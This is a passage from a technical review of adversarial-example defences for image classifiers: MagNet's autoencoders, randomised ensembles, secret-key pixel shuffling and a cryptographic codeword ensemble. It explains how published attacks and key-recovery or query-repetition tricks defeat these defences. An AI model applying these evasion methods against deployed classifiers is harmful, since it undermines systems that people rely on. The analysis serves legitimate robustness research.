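‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ_c(x′) + d·ℓ_d(x′).

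The first term keeps the change small. The second adds up, over all 32 reformers, how far the classifier is from giving the wrong label the attacker wants. The third adds up how far the picture exceeds each detector's threshold. The search sets the weights c and d by repeated halving.

Carlini and Wagner also left some margin for autoencoders they had never seen. They set their detectors to reject 1% of normal pictures, ten times the defender's rate, so a picture that passed these would probably pass the defender's as well. They required the wrong label to win by a small margin on each reformer.

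They then gave the finished pictures to a MagNet with different autoencoders. Hiding the choice of autoencoder stopped almost none of them, as the attack succeeded on 99% of the MNIST pictures and 100% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. MagNet did make the attacker change the pictures more. The average distortion, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, was about 37% higher than on the unprotected classifier for MNIST (2.25 instead of 1.64) and 50% higher for CIFAR-10 (0.45 instead of 0.30). Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, the change is 0.8% of each pixel value's range instead of 0.5%.

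The sources give different sizes for the defender's collection. Carlini and Wagner write that the defender uses 16 autoencoders, but Meng and Chen's experiment had eight, and Adam and colleagues also give eight. Carlini and Wagner trained their own version of the defence, partly because the published code did not include the CIFAR-10 part, so 16 may be the number they chose. They do not say whether their version used the diversity term, so their result is not a clean test of it. Having 16 autoencoders instead of eight adds one bit of secret randomness, which hardly matters to an attack that doesn't try to guess the pick.

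### Why the analogy failed

MagNet's autoencoders all learn to copy the same pictures, and the attacker can train more of them by the same procedure. Carlini and Wagner therefore needed only an input that fools a typical autoencoder trained this way, and never had to find out which one the defender had picked. By contrast, decrypting with a cipher key that is wrong in a single bit produces nonsense, so a brute-force attacker learns nothing about one key from trying another.

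A rough calculation shows why 32 autoencoders can be enough. If one autoencoder in ten resisted a given picture, the chance that 32 randomly trained ones would include none that did is 0.9³², or about 3%. The real odds are somewhat worse for the attacker because the picture is fitted to those particular 32, so the safety margins help. Adding autoencoders to the defender's collection doesn't change this calculation, because the new ones come from the same population. Meng and Chen's measurement can still be correct, because a picture that beats one autoencoder may fail on the other seven, while a picture that beats 32 works on nearly all.

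An attacker may not need to know that a classifier uses MagNet. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) built examples on the unprotected classifier with an attack that also limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which concentrates the change on the pixels that matter. About 90% of these examples on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10 got past MagNet, compared with 10% and 52% for Carlini and Wagner's standard attack. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce Meng and Chen's strong results, so their copy of MagNet may have been weaker than the original. Even so, the gap between the two attacks on the same copy is large.

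Adam and colleagues tried to make the collection too large to average over. They placed an autoencoder at the input and after each layer of the classifier, and switched each one on or off at random. Eight positions give 2⁸ = 256 arrangements (the paper prints 64). In their test with three positions, an attack on the arrangement with all three autoencoders on also succeeded 78% to 96% of the time against the other arrangements with an autoencoder at the input. It succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against those with autoencoders only deeper in the network. For this attack, the seven defended arrangements fell into two groups, so the secret was much smaller than the number of arrangements suggested.

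### A fixed choice and a fresh draw

MagNet's defender may keep one secretly chosen autoencoder for a long time or choose again at random for every picture, as Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues do. Suppose the attacker has eight examples, each of which beats exactly one of eight autoencoders, as in Meng and Chen's test. If the defender keeps the same autoencoder, the attacker can try the examples in turn and will succeed after 4.5 attempts on average and eight at most. The successful example then keeps working until the defender changes the autoencoder. If the defender chooses again for every picture, each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of success, so the attacker needs eight attempts on average and may need many more.

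With a fresh draw, this attacker thus needs fewer than twice as many attempts. The main effect is that no such example works reliably. This matters if the attacker needs the wrong answer every time, but not if one success is enough, as when a malicious file has to get past a filter once.

An attacker can also plan for the random choice in advance. The usual method, expectation over transformation, looks for the input that does best on average over the possible choices. At each step the attacker calculates the gradient for every member, averages the gradients weighted by each member's chance of being picked, and changes the input in that direction. If there are too many possible choices to list, the attacker averages over a sample. Carlini and Wagner's sum over 32 autoencoders is similar, but the attacker has to supply the sample because the real members are hidden.

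### The debate on randomised ensembles

MagNet's random pick would be easier to justify if it still helped when the attacker knew every autoencoder. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, claimed this for a random choice between two classifiers. Their attacker knows both classifiers and the exact probability of each, but not the outcome of the draw, which is repeated on every call.

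They treat attack and defence as a game in which the attacker is penalised slightly for each change. They prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case risk. To build the mixture, they take the best attack on the existing classifier, train a second classifier that labels the attacked inputs correctly, and choose between the two at random. An attack that works on one should fail on the other.

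In their illustration, an attacker can fool a simple classifier on eight points. Moving its boundary to resist the attack leaves seven vulnerable points. If the old and new classifiers are each used half the time, two of the original eight attacks always succeed, the other six succeed half the time, and three new attacks also succeed half the time. The expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

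Pinot and colleagues started with a classifier that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. They trained a second classifier on adversarial examples made to fool the first, and used it for 20% of the inputs. Under an attack that averaged over the two classifiers, the mixture classified 55% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

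Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the averaging attack was the weak point of this evaluation. For example, one classifier might be fooled if the input moves 0.9 to the right and the other if it moves 0.9 upwards, with the total distance limited to 1. The averaged gradient points diagonally, so at the limit the input has moved about 0.71 in each direction. This fools neither classifier, and the ensemble looks perfectly robust. Moving straight right would have fooled it half the time. For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that averaging amounts to attacking a blended classifier that need not be in the ensemble.

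Their own attack, ARC, takes the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each member, it finds the smallest change that crosses that member's decision boundary, combines this with the change so far, scales the result to the permitted size, and keeps it only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. They tested ARC on ensembles they had trained with Pinot and colleagues' method. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly when no pixel value may change by more than about 3% of its range (1.6% for ImageNet).

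| Data | One adversarially trained model | Random pair, averaging attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

The random pair did worse than the single model on every dataset. The best policy was to always use the adversarially trained classifier.

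Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three models trained with DVERGE, the method that gives members different weaknesses. Each model withstood about 87% of the examples built against the others, much like MagNet's autoencoders. A random choice among the three scored 43.4% under the averaging attack and 14.9% under ARC. If ARC had fooled only one member per picture, the score would have been near 58%, so ARC must often have found a single change that fooled two or all three members. Low transfer between pairs of models is therefore poor evidence that no joint attack exists.

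*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already warned that an attack on the average of several classifiers may be arbitrarily ineffective. It also proves that finding the optimal attack is NP-hard in general once the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is the closest a random ensemble comes to the computational hardness that a cipher relies on, but the result concerns the worst case and the best possible attack, so a real attacker can settle for a good attack on an ordinary ensemble.

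Pinot and colleagues' theorem still holds, since they proved that a better mixture exists, not that their training method finds it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) continues the theoretical case, arguing that both attacker and defender should randomise. It gives the example of a random classifier that makes every available attack fail half the time.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) later showed when a random choice between two known classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each classifier err, and let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but cannot fool both with a single change. A random choice beats the better classifier alone if and only if P > |η₁ − η₂|. Choosing each with equal probability is then best, and the attacker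 succeeds on an average of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2 of the inputs.

With η₁ = 0.5, η₂ = 0.6 and P = 0.3, an even split lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.4. With P = 0.05 it gives 0.525, so the defender should use the first classifier alone. Transfer makes P hard to raise in practice. The method of Pinot and colleagues is also limited because an attacker can fool its second classifier on every input, so η₂ = 1. Even an ideal pair cannot have a risk below half that of the weaker classifier.

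Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a new training method, BARRE. They report that it is about as robust as adversarial training and a leading ensemble that combines all its members' outputs. The combined ensemble needs four to five times the computation of a single model, while BARRE runs only one member on each call. They argue for random selection because it saves computation, and they assume the attacker knows all the members.

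Even the random draw may not need to be secret. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) converts a classifier that adds random noise to each input into a deterministic one by drawing the noise t times in advance, reusing those draws for every input, and taking the majority of the t answers. It proves that the deterministic classifier keeps the performance of the random one, though each call requires t runs of the model instead of one.

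## Secret image keys and a hidden majority vote (2018–2024)

MagNet's defender hid a choice among eight autoencoders, which amounts to a three-bit key. From 2018, other researchers gave image classifiers much longer keys. The key determines how the system scrambles each picture before classifying it, and the classifier trains only on pictures scrambled the same way. An attacker without the key can't calculate the gradient through the scrambling step, even if everything else about the system is public.

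### One secret pixel order per classifier

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) starts from Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker knows the algorithm and the architecture, has the training data, and sees the label for any input, but lacks the key and can't observe anything inside the system. This last condition is necessary because an attacker who saw the scrambled images could easily work out the key. The classifier therefore has to run on a protected server or chip.

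In Taran and colleagues' experiments, the key is a random reordering of the pixels, the same for every picture. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, which can be ordered in about 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ ways, too many to try them all. They also want each copy of a classifier to have its own key. For example, each self-driving car would carry a classifier trained on its own pixel order, so an attack prepared on one car should fail on the others.

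The defence was tested by giving keyed classifiers adversarial examples built on ordinary ones. Three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack made the ordinary digit classifier err on practically every picture, but the keyed one erred on 8.6% to 14.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the keyed classifier's error rate under these attacks was 12.1% to 13.5%, slightly above its 11.5% on unattacked pictures. A cruder attack that takes a single gradient step was more effective, raising the keyed classifier's error rate to 18.0% on digits and 27.5% on clothing.

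These examples came from models trained only on unscrambled pictures. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker can also pick a key at random, train a keyed classifier, and use that as the surrogate. Taran and colleagues don't report testing this attack, and they left gradient-free attacks to future work.

A long key also doesn't guarantee that classifiers trained with different keys will differ much. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for each pixel, so reordering the pixels only reorders the weights. Training with any key therefore produces the same range of classifiers as training without one. Taran and colleagues used convolutional networks, which look at small neighbourhoods of pixels. Scrambling destroys those neighbourhoods, so the key changes what the network can learn, but it also makes learning harder. Two other researchers later tested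 this scheme on CIFAR-10 and measured 65.2% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for an undefended classifier.

### Several keyed channels

Taran and three colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy in *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020). They run several classifiers, called channels, each with its own key, and combine the outputs:

1. A filter compares each pixel with the median of its 3×3 neighbourhood. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter replaces the pixel with the neighbourhood's average.
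2. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the picture as a table of frequencies, which the system divides into four quarters.
3. The system keeps the low-frequency quarter unchanged. In one of the other three, the key decides which values change sign.
4. The system converts the table back into a picture and passes it to a classifier trained with the same sign changes.
5. The system adds up the class scores from all channels and returns the class with the highest total.

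A quarter of the table for a 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture has 16×16 values, so each key has 256 bits, as many as the longest AES key. The sign changes are almost invisible in the resulting picture, which helps accuracy. But classifiers with different keys therefore receive nearly the same pictures, so they may well share weaknesses.

The defender can also use a random subset of the channels. Choosing five of 15 channels gives 3,003 possible subsets. The paper treats this as an obstacle for the attacker and asserts that no single change can fool all the classifiers at once. The attack on MagNet gives reason to doubt that, because the attacker succeeded using 32 autoencoders of their own.

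In the first grey-box test, the attacker trains one ordinary classifier with the right architecture and data, then sends adversarial examples made against it to the keyed system. On CIFAR-10, two versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack left the system's error rate about the same as an ordinary classifier's on clean pictures, and the third succeeded about 2% of the time. This test shows little about the keys, because the examples also transferred poorly to an ordinary classifier that differed from the attacker's only in its random starting parameters, and the attack ran at its lowest confidence setting, as in MagNet's evaluation.

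The second grey-box test comes closer to what Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The attacker trains a complete multi-channel system with different keys and attacks that copy. The resulting examples raised the defender's error rate by at most half a percentage point. The attack was OnePixel, which changes one, three or five pixels without using gradients. An attacker with full access to the copy, including its keys, could use much stronger methods.

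OnePixel was also the black-box attack. It raised the error rate of ordinary VGG16 classifiers to 60–80% and of ResNet18 classifiers to 35–60%, while the keyed system stayed at its normal error rate. The filter in step 1, which uses no key, may explain much of this difference. An attack that changes five pixels has to change them a lot, and the filter removes pixels that stand out from their neighbours.

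### Shuffled blocks and a front-end model

MaungMaung AprilPyone and Hitoshi Kiya of Tokyo Metropolitan University took a different approach to the accuracy problem. Their single-key defence, *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), cuts the picture into square blocks and shuffles the values within each block, using the same order for every block. A 2×2 block has four pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the key reorders 12 numbers. It might move the top left pixel's red value into the bottom right pixel's blue position. This preserves the coarse layout of the picture and most of the accuracy. Larger blocks destroy more of the picture, which lowers accuracy but makes attacks harder.

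This defence resists gradient attacks when the key is secret. But attackers who query it don't need the key, so AprilPyone and Kiya proposed an ensemble in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They train N classifiers, each on pictures shuffled with its own key. One of them, the front-end model, shows users its class probabilities. All N models vote, and the label with the most votes wins. In the version they recommend, the front-end model uses 16×16 blocks and the others use 2×2 blocks.

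They tested it on CIFAR-10 with three score-based attacks, none of which could change a pixel value by more than about 3% of its range. SPSA estimates the gradient from the scores of randomly altered copies of the picture. NATTACK learns a probability distribution around the picture from which most samples are adversarial, and it was allowed up to 30,000 queries. The Square attack was allowed 2,000. The table gives, in per cent, the accuracy on unattacked pictures and the attack success rate on 1,000 pictures that the ensemble had classified correctly.

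| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | SPSA | NATTACK | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.45 | 100.00 | 99.64 | 99.19 |
| One key, whole picture scrambled (Taran and colleagues) | 65.16 | 99.70 | 99.40 | 98.80 |
| One key, 4×4 blocks | 91.84 | 99.71 | 99.90 | 98.86 |
| Nine models, all 2×2 blocks | 95.38 | 58.33 | 9.21 | 11.32 |
| Nine models, all 4×4 blocks | 93.17 | 34.29 | 8.98 | 10.38 |
| Nine models, all 8×8 blocks | 88.47 | 44.52 | 8.90 | 16.05 |
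| Nine models, all 16×16 blocks | 79.63 | 25.71 | 6.18 | 16.49 |
| Nine models, front end 4×4, others 2×2 | 95.30 | 30.95 | 6.45 | 7.12 |
| Nine models, front end 8×8, others 2×2 | 95.31 | 17.39 | 1.46 | 3.46 |
| Nine models, front end 16×16, others 2×2 | 95.56 | 8.90 | 1.73 | 0.82 |

A single key, whatever its length, gave no protection against query attacks, which succeeded about 99% of the time. In these attacks, the attacker submits pictures to the keyed classifier. Cryptographers expect a cipher to withstand the nearest equivalent, in which the attacker chooses messages and sees them encrypted.

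The nine-model ensemble did far better, though three models would have given most of the benefit. The next table gives the recommended design's accuracy in per cent by ensemble size.

| Models | No attack | SPSA | NATTACK | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.46 | 83.69 | 92.14 | 90.59 |
| 5 | 95.28 | 86.44 | 93.89 | 92.86 |
| 7 | 95.36 | 87.13 | 94.20 | 93.24 |
| 9 | 95.56 | 86.97 | 94.59 | 93.56 |

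Using nine models instead of three triples the computation for every user and raises accuracy under the SPSA attack by about three percentage points. Some of that gain reflects the larger ensemble's higher accuracy without an attack.

### What the attacks could read

All three attacks were guided by the front-end model's probabilities, but the label was decided by a vote of nine models, including the front end. When the front-end model's block size went from 4×4 to 16×16 and the other eight models kept their 2×2 blocks, SPSA's success rate dropped from 31% to 9%. This is consistent with the attack following the front-end model's scores, since changing one of nine voters should have had little effect on an attack guided by the vote.

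In effect, the attacker optimised a picture against the front-end model and relied on it transferring to the hidden majority. The design deliberately makes the front-end model a bad surrogate by giving it heavily scrambled pictures while the others see nearly normal ones. The attacker could do better by training surrogates that resemble the hidden models. When all nine models used 2×2 blocks, SPSA succeeded 58% of the time using the scores of only one of them, so examples made on one such model often fooled others with different keys. Anyone who has read the paper can train several 2×2 models under random keys and attack them with gradients, without sending any queries.

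An attacker can also easily notice that the probabilities are misleading. Nine voting models with 16×16 blocks classified 79.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, and a single such model is probably no better. The final vote in the recommended design is correct on 95.6%. So on about one picture in six, the probabilities favour one class while the system returns another. The attacker can then ignore the probabilities and use only the returned label.

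A decision-based attack uses only the label a classifier returns, and AprilPyone and Kiya didn't run one. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on the nine-model vote, so the number of queries it would take is unknown. In the existing tests, the vote benefited because the attacker looked at the wrong output. A service that returned only the label would have stopped SPSA, NATTACK and Square without any keys or extra models.

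### Four keyed transformers with a random vote

*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024), from the same university, tested an ensemble whose scores the attacker can see. The ensemble consists of four copies of a pre-trained vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and relates the patches to each other. Each copy was fine-tuned on pictures shuffled in 16×16 blocks with a different key. One version of the ensemble averages all four outputs, and the other averages three or four outputs chosen at random for each query. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The gradient attack was run without the keys.

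| Defence | No attack | Gradient attack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transformer, no key | 99.03 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| One transformer, one key | 97.69 | 93.78 | 0.43 |
| Four keyed transformers, all averaged | 98.27 | 98.24 | 1.54 |
| Four keyed transformers, random three or four averaged | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 |

An ensemble of four models with secret keys and a fixed average kept only 1.5% accuracy against the Square attack, and adding a fifth model raised this only to 1.7%. The keys and extra models therefore added almost no protection once the attacker could see the combined score. On ImageNet, the fixed ensemble kept 7.4% accuracy and the random one 67.0%. These results suggest that the low attack success rates against AprilPyone and Kiya's ensemble depended on the front-end model, though they don't test this directly because that ensemble used another type of network and a majority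 vote.

Almost all the protection against Square came from the random selection, and four models allow only five selections. The random selection makes scores vary even for identical pictures. The standard version of Square submits each candidate once, which doesn't show whether a new picture or a new selection improved the score. An attacker can find out by repeating each query. Suppose the four models give a picture probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for the correct class. The average of all four is 0.70, and the averages of three are about 0.63, 0.67, 0.73 and 0.77. After seeing all five values, the attacker can pick out 0.70, because it is the mean of the other four. Multiplying it by four gives the sum, 2.8, and subtracting three times each remaining value from that sum gives each model's probability.

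If the five selections are equally likely, seeing all of them takes about 11 queries on average. The attacker then has the score of the fixed ensemble, against which Square nearly always succeeded. Random selection would therefore make an attack take about 11 times as many queries, provided that the system returns its probabilities with enough digits. That would hinder the attacker, particularly if the service limits queries. Iijima and colleagues don't report an attack that repeats queries, so the 76.5% doesn't measure accuracy against an adaptive attack.

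They also compare their ensemble with the best entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Under the ranking's full set of attacks on CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 76.3% and the leading adversarially trained model scored 71.1%. But that model faced attackers who knew everything about it, whereas the ensemble's attackers lacked the keys.

### Leaked keys

Iijima and colleagues measured how much accuracy the random ensemble kept when the attacker knew some of the four keys and ran a gradient attack:

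| Leaked keys | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.22 |
| 1 | 95.65 |
| 2 | 27.86 |
| 4 | 0.26 |

The four-key ensemble tolerates one leaked key, which a single keyed model does not. An attacker with two keys can already get most pictures misclassified. The fooled models then supply at least half of the average in most selections, and the attack evidently makes them confident enough to outweigh the rest. The tolerance for one leak helps only if the keys leak separately. Every call needs all four, so a simple deployment keeps them on one machine, where an intruder who finds one would find them all.

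### Replacing and guessing keys

Carlini and colleagues ask that a legitimate secret be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. Drawing a new pixel order takes almost no time, but the classifier then has to be retrained to work with it. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) timed this step in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (the first author is the AprilPyone of the 2020 papers). They retrained all the parameters of a pre-trained transformer for a new key in about 900 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, or 60 processor-hours. A nine-model ensemble of this kind would need about 540 processor-hours. An operator could do that after a break-in, though hardly every day, and it is far more work than Kerckhoffs's correspondents needed to agree on a new word.

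MaungMaung and colleagues also tried LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. It took 20 processor-hours per key. They tested the LoRA model and a fully retrained one against an attacker who knows the method, guesses a key, fine-tunes a surrogate with it, and builds adversarial examples on the surrogate. With 16×16 blocks, the fully retrained model kept 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet, close to its 82.0% without an attack. The LoRA model kept 0.7%. They suspect that LoRA doesn't adapt the first layer enough to capture the shuffling. With 4×4 blocks, the LoRA model kept 51.6%, so replacing keys with less computation gave up much or all of the protection.

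The result for full retraining is the best evidence that image keys can hinder transfer attacks. However, it comes from one type of surrogate, and the attack that beat MagNet used 32 surrogates at once. Fully retraining 32 surrogates would take the attacker about 1,920 processor-hours, and they would only have to do it once. MaungMaung and colleagues also didn't query the keyed model itself. They intend these models for phones and cars, where an attacker who owns the device can query the model for free.

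Other work tried to get around the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), also by AprilPyone and Kiya, added two keyed transforms, one that flips bits and one that encrypts pixel values, and included attacks that estimate the key. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), Rusu, Calian and colleagues attacked the single-key shuffling defence with its recommended 4×4 blocks, under its designers' assumption that the attacker knows everything except the key. They report that their attack, which learns a substitute for the secret step, defeats the defence. Taran and colleagues had thought that an attacker who can't see inside the system couldn't learn such a substitute.

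The 2×2 blocks in the nine-model ensemble are even weaker in this respect. The 12 values in a block can be ordered in 12! ways, about 479 million, which amounts to a 29-bit key. If an attacker obtained one member's parameters without its key, testing every order on ten pictures would take 4.8 billion model runs, or five and a half days at 10,000 runs a second. The attacker could probably stop much sooner, since a mostly correct order may raise the model's accuracy. As in double DES, the work of finding separate keys adds up instead of multiplying.

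Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sitatapatra*, claimed less for their keys. Each key is a formula that limits the values a network may produce internally during training, and a detector raises an alarm when an input breaks the limit. They say that an attacker with access to one device can still build adversarial examples from its inputs and outputs, and that the key should only stop those examples from working on devices with other keys. Even that protection depended on which keys they compared. Examples made under 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 worked almost equally well on a network with 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, so there are fewer useful keys than formulas.

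Shumailov and colleagues considered a separate key for every cheap camera impractical because each key needs its own training. They suggested a separate key for each bank's cameras and a few dozen families of keys for the mass market, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards do. An attacker who buys a home camera could then attack other cameras in its family, but the same adversarial examples shouldn't work on a bank's cameras.

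## A randomised ensemble with a security proof (2019)

The designers of keyed image classifiers hid how the system scrambles a picture and tested their keys by running attacks. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Kevin Shi, Daniel Hsu and Allison Bishop instead hid what each member of an ensemble learns to recognise, and tried to prove the result secure. Their secret is a random table of bits. The attacker may know everything else, including the training pictures, the training algorithm and the voting rule. The members run on a server, so the attacker sees only the final answer.

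### One random codeword per class

The design adapts error-correcting output codes, an older method that turns a problem with many classes into many two-way problems. For N classes and M members, it works as follows:

1. The defender draws a random codeword of M bits for each class, with 0 and 1 equally likely at every position.
2. Member j learns to output bit j of the codeword that belongs to the picture's class.
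3. For a new picture, the system collects the M outputs into a string and finds the codeword that differs from it in the fewest positions.
4. If the number of differing positions is below M·r, where r is a threshold the defender sets, the system answers with that class. Otherwise it abstains.

Suppose the codewords for cat, dog and ship begin with 10, 11 and 01. The first member learns to separate ships from cats and dogs, and the second learns to separate cats from dogs and ships. An attacker doesn't know which classes each member groups together.

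With N = 10, M = 100 and r = 0.1, the system names a class only if fewer than 10 members disagree with its codeword. Two random codewords differ in about 50 positions. Suppose the codewords for cat and dog differ in exactly 50, and every member is correct on an image of a cat. To make the system answer "dog", the attacker must flip at least 41 of those 50 members and few or none of the others. Flipping only 10 to 40 of the 50 makes the system abstain, which Shi, Hsu and Bishop count as a successful defence.

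They argue that the scheme doesn't rely on obscurity, because any owner can draw new random bits. Each new draw requires retraining all M members, so the secret is easier to replace than a design but much harder to replace than a key.

### What the reduction proves

Cryptographers rarely prove outright that a system is secure. They usually give a reduction, a proof that anyone who can break the system could also solve some simpler problem. The system is then secure if the simpler problem is hard, an unproven claim called the security assumption. *Cryptographic approaches to security and optimization in machine learning* (Shi, 2020), a doctoral thesis that develops the 2019 work, gives the example of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but cryptographers trust the candidates because attacks on them keep failing. A reduction lets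 researchers concentrate their attacks on the simpler problem instead of on every system built from it.

In the simple problem, the attacker faces a single hidden member and cannot query it. The attacker has a picture of class y and wants the member to respond as it would to class t. The attacker knows that the member gives y and t different bits, but not which bits the other N − 2 classes received. The attacker must find one small change to the picture that flips the member's output for nearly every way of drawing those bits. The share of draws for which the change fails is δ.

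Suppose somebody has a method that breaks the whole ensemble. Because the data and the algorithm are public, an attacker who faces the single hidden member can train M − 1 further members with random bits and run the method on the resulting ensemble. The method returns a picture that moves the ensemble to class t, so the picture must flip most of the members that separate y from t. The defender drew the hidden member in the same way, so the picture probably flips that one too.

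Apart from an error term for what the queries reveal, the chance ε that an attack on the ensemble succeeds is then limited by

ε < exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²),

provided that δ is greater than 2r. With 100 members, r = 0.1 and a change that fails on half the draws, the limit is 1.1%. With 200 members it is 0.012%. The proof counts all N − 1 wrong classes at one step and later drops that factor, so with ten classes an attacker who would accept any wrong answer might do up to nine times better.

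The ensemble's security depends on δ. In the cat example, a change that flips each of the 50 separating members with probability 0.5 has about a three-in-a-million chance of flipping at least 41 of them. That chance rises to 44% if the probability is 0.8, and to nearly 100% if it is 0.95. The members are independent because the defender draws their bits separately, but they all train on the same pictures, so a single change may work on most of them. Adding members doesn't help if the change is likely to flip each one.

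The security assumption is that no allowed change works on nearly all draws. For any power c, the failure rate of every allowed change is at least 1/Nᶜ once the number of classes, N, is large enough. It doesn't limit the attacker's computing power, but it doesn't specify how large N must be, so no experiment with ten classes can confirm or refute it. The assumption was also new, whereas cryptographers have tried to break their standard assumptions for decades.

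### What a query reveals about one member

The reduction needs the ensemble's answers to be independent of the hidden member. If they weren't, the homemade ensemble might answer differently, and the attacker's final picture could exploit what the answers had revealed. Lemma A.1 limits this leak. For a query fixed in advance, the chance that one member changes the answer is at most

4N · √((1 − r)/(2πMr)) · 2^(−M(1 − H₂(r))).

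N is the number of classes, M the number of members and r the threshold. H₂(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) is the binary entropy, which is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability r.

A member can change the answer only if the outputs of the other M − 1 members put the vote on the edge between naming a class and abstaining. Shi, Hsu and Bishop count at most 2N·C(M − 1, Mr) strings of M − 1 bits on this edge, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They give each string a probability of 1/2^(M−1), because a member is equally likely to output 0 or 1 when the defender draws its bits at random. A standard estimate of C then gives the formula.

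For N = 10, M = 100 and r = 0.1:

- H₂(0.1) is 0.469, so the exponent is −100 × 0.531 = −53.1, and 2^(−53.1) is about 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁶.
- The square root is 0.12, and multiplying it by 4N = 40 gives about 4.8.
- The product is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 5 in 10¹⁶.

If this held for every query, adding members would work much like lengthening a key. Going from 100 to 200 members doubles the computation on every call, but lowers the limit on the leak from 5 in 10¹⁶ to about 4 in 10³². Every two or so additional members halve the limit. An extra key bit does the same with almost no added computation, but in both cases the defender's work grows linearly while the attacker's chances shrink exponentially.

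### A gap in the lemma

The count of strings is correct, but the probability assigned to them is wrong for ordinary pictures. Averaged over all draws, a member outputs 0 and 1 equally often, but its output depends on the codewords because it has learned to output the cat's bit when given a picture of a cat. If the 100 outputs were independent of the codewords, they would come close enough to some codeword only about once in 6 × 10¹⁶ pictures, and the ensemble would abstain on practically everything. But in the experiments it classified ordinary pictures.

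The lemma's formula therefore suits a query such as random noise, where the outputs may be unrelated to any codeword. For a picture that resembles the training data, the leak depends on the probability that a randomly drawn member gets it wrong. For r = 0.1, the table gives the probability that the other members are exactly one error short of making the ensemble abstain, so that the remaining member's output determines the answer.

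| Members | Lemma's limit | Picture that 1% of members misread | Picture that 10% misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 in 10⁸ | 1 in 740 | 18% |
| 100 | 5 in 10¹⁶ | 7 in 10⁷ | 13% |
| 200 | 4 in 10³² | 3 in 10¹³ | 9% |

For an easy picture, the chance still falls exponentially as the ensemble grows, although far more slowly than the lemma implies. For a picture that about one member in ten misclassifies, it falls only as 1/√M. An attacker can find such pictures without any queries, by training some random members of their own and looking for pictures that a tenth of them misclassify.

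This isn't an attack in itself, because knowing that one member decided an answer is far from enough to learn that member's bits. But the theorem relies on the lemma for every query, so its guarantee doesn't cover queries near the threshold, which give the attacker the most information.

### Fixed and adaptive queries

Even without this gap, the theorem covers only queries that the attacker chooses before seeing any answers. Shi describes this as one epoch of adaptive queries. The term comes from an attack in which the attacker first trains a surrogate on public pictures. In each epoch, the attacker then generates new pictures from the surrogate, has the target label them in one batch, and retrains the surrogate on those labels. The first batch depends only on public information, so the theorem applies to it. It doesn't apply to later batches because the attacker chooses them using earlier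 answers.

From then on, if the ensemble answers "cat" for one picture and abstains on another, the attacker can repeatedly halve the gap between them to find where the output changes. Near that point, a single member's vote can decide the answer, however likely or unlikely that was for a picture chosen in advance. The attacker's final picture may also fit the particular members the defender trained, whereas the assumption concerns a change that must work across random draws.

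Shi acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover attacks that follow the boundary step by step, and estimates that they need 10,000 queries or more. ADBA later needed only hundreds against single models. Such an attack can still get useful information from an ensemble that abstains, because the attacker can start from a real dog image and move towards the cat image for as long as the ensemble still answers "dog". Whether that path ends close enough to the cat image is unknown.

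### Tests with ten classes

Shi, Hsu and Bishop tested the assumption and the complete ensemble separately, each on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To test the assumption, they trained 30 random members and attacked an ordinary ten-class model. They then measured how often the resulting images flipped the output of a member that separated the original class from the target class.

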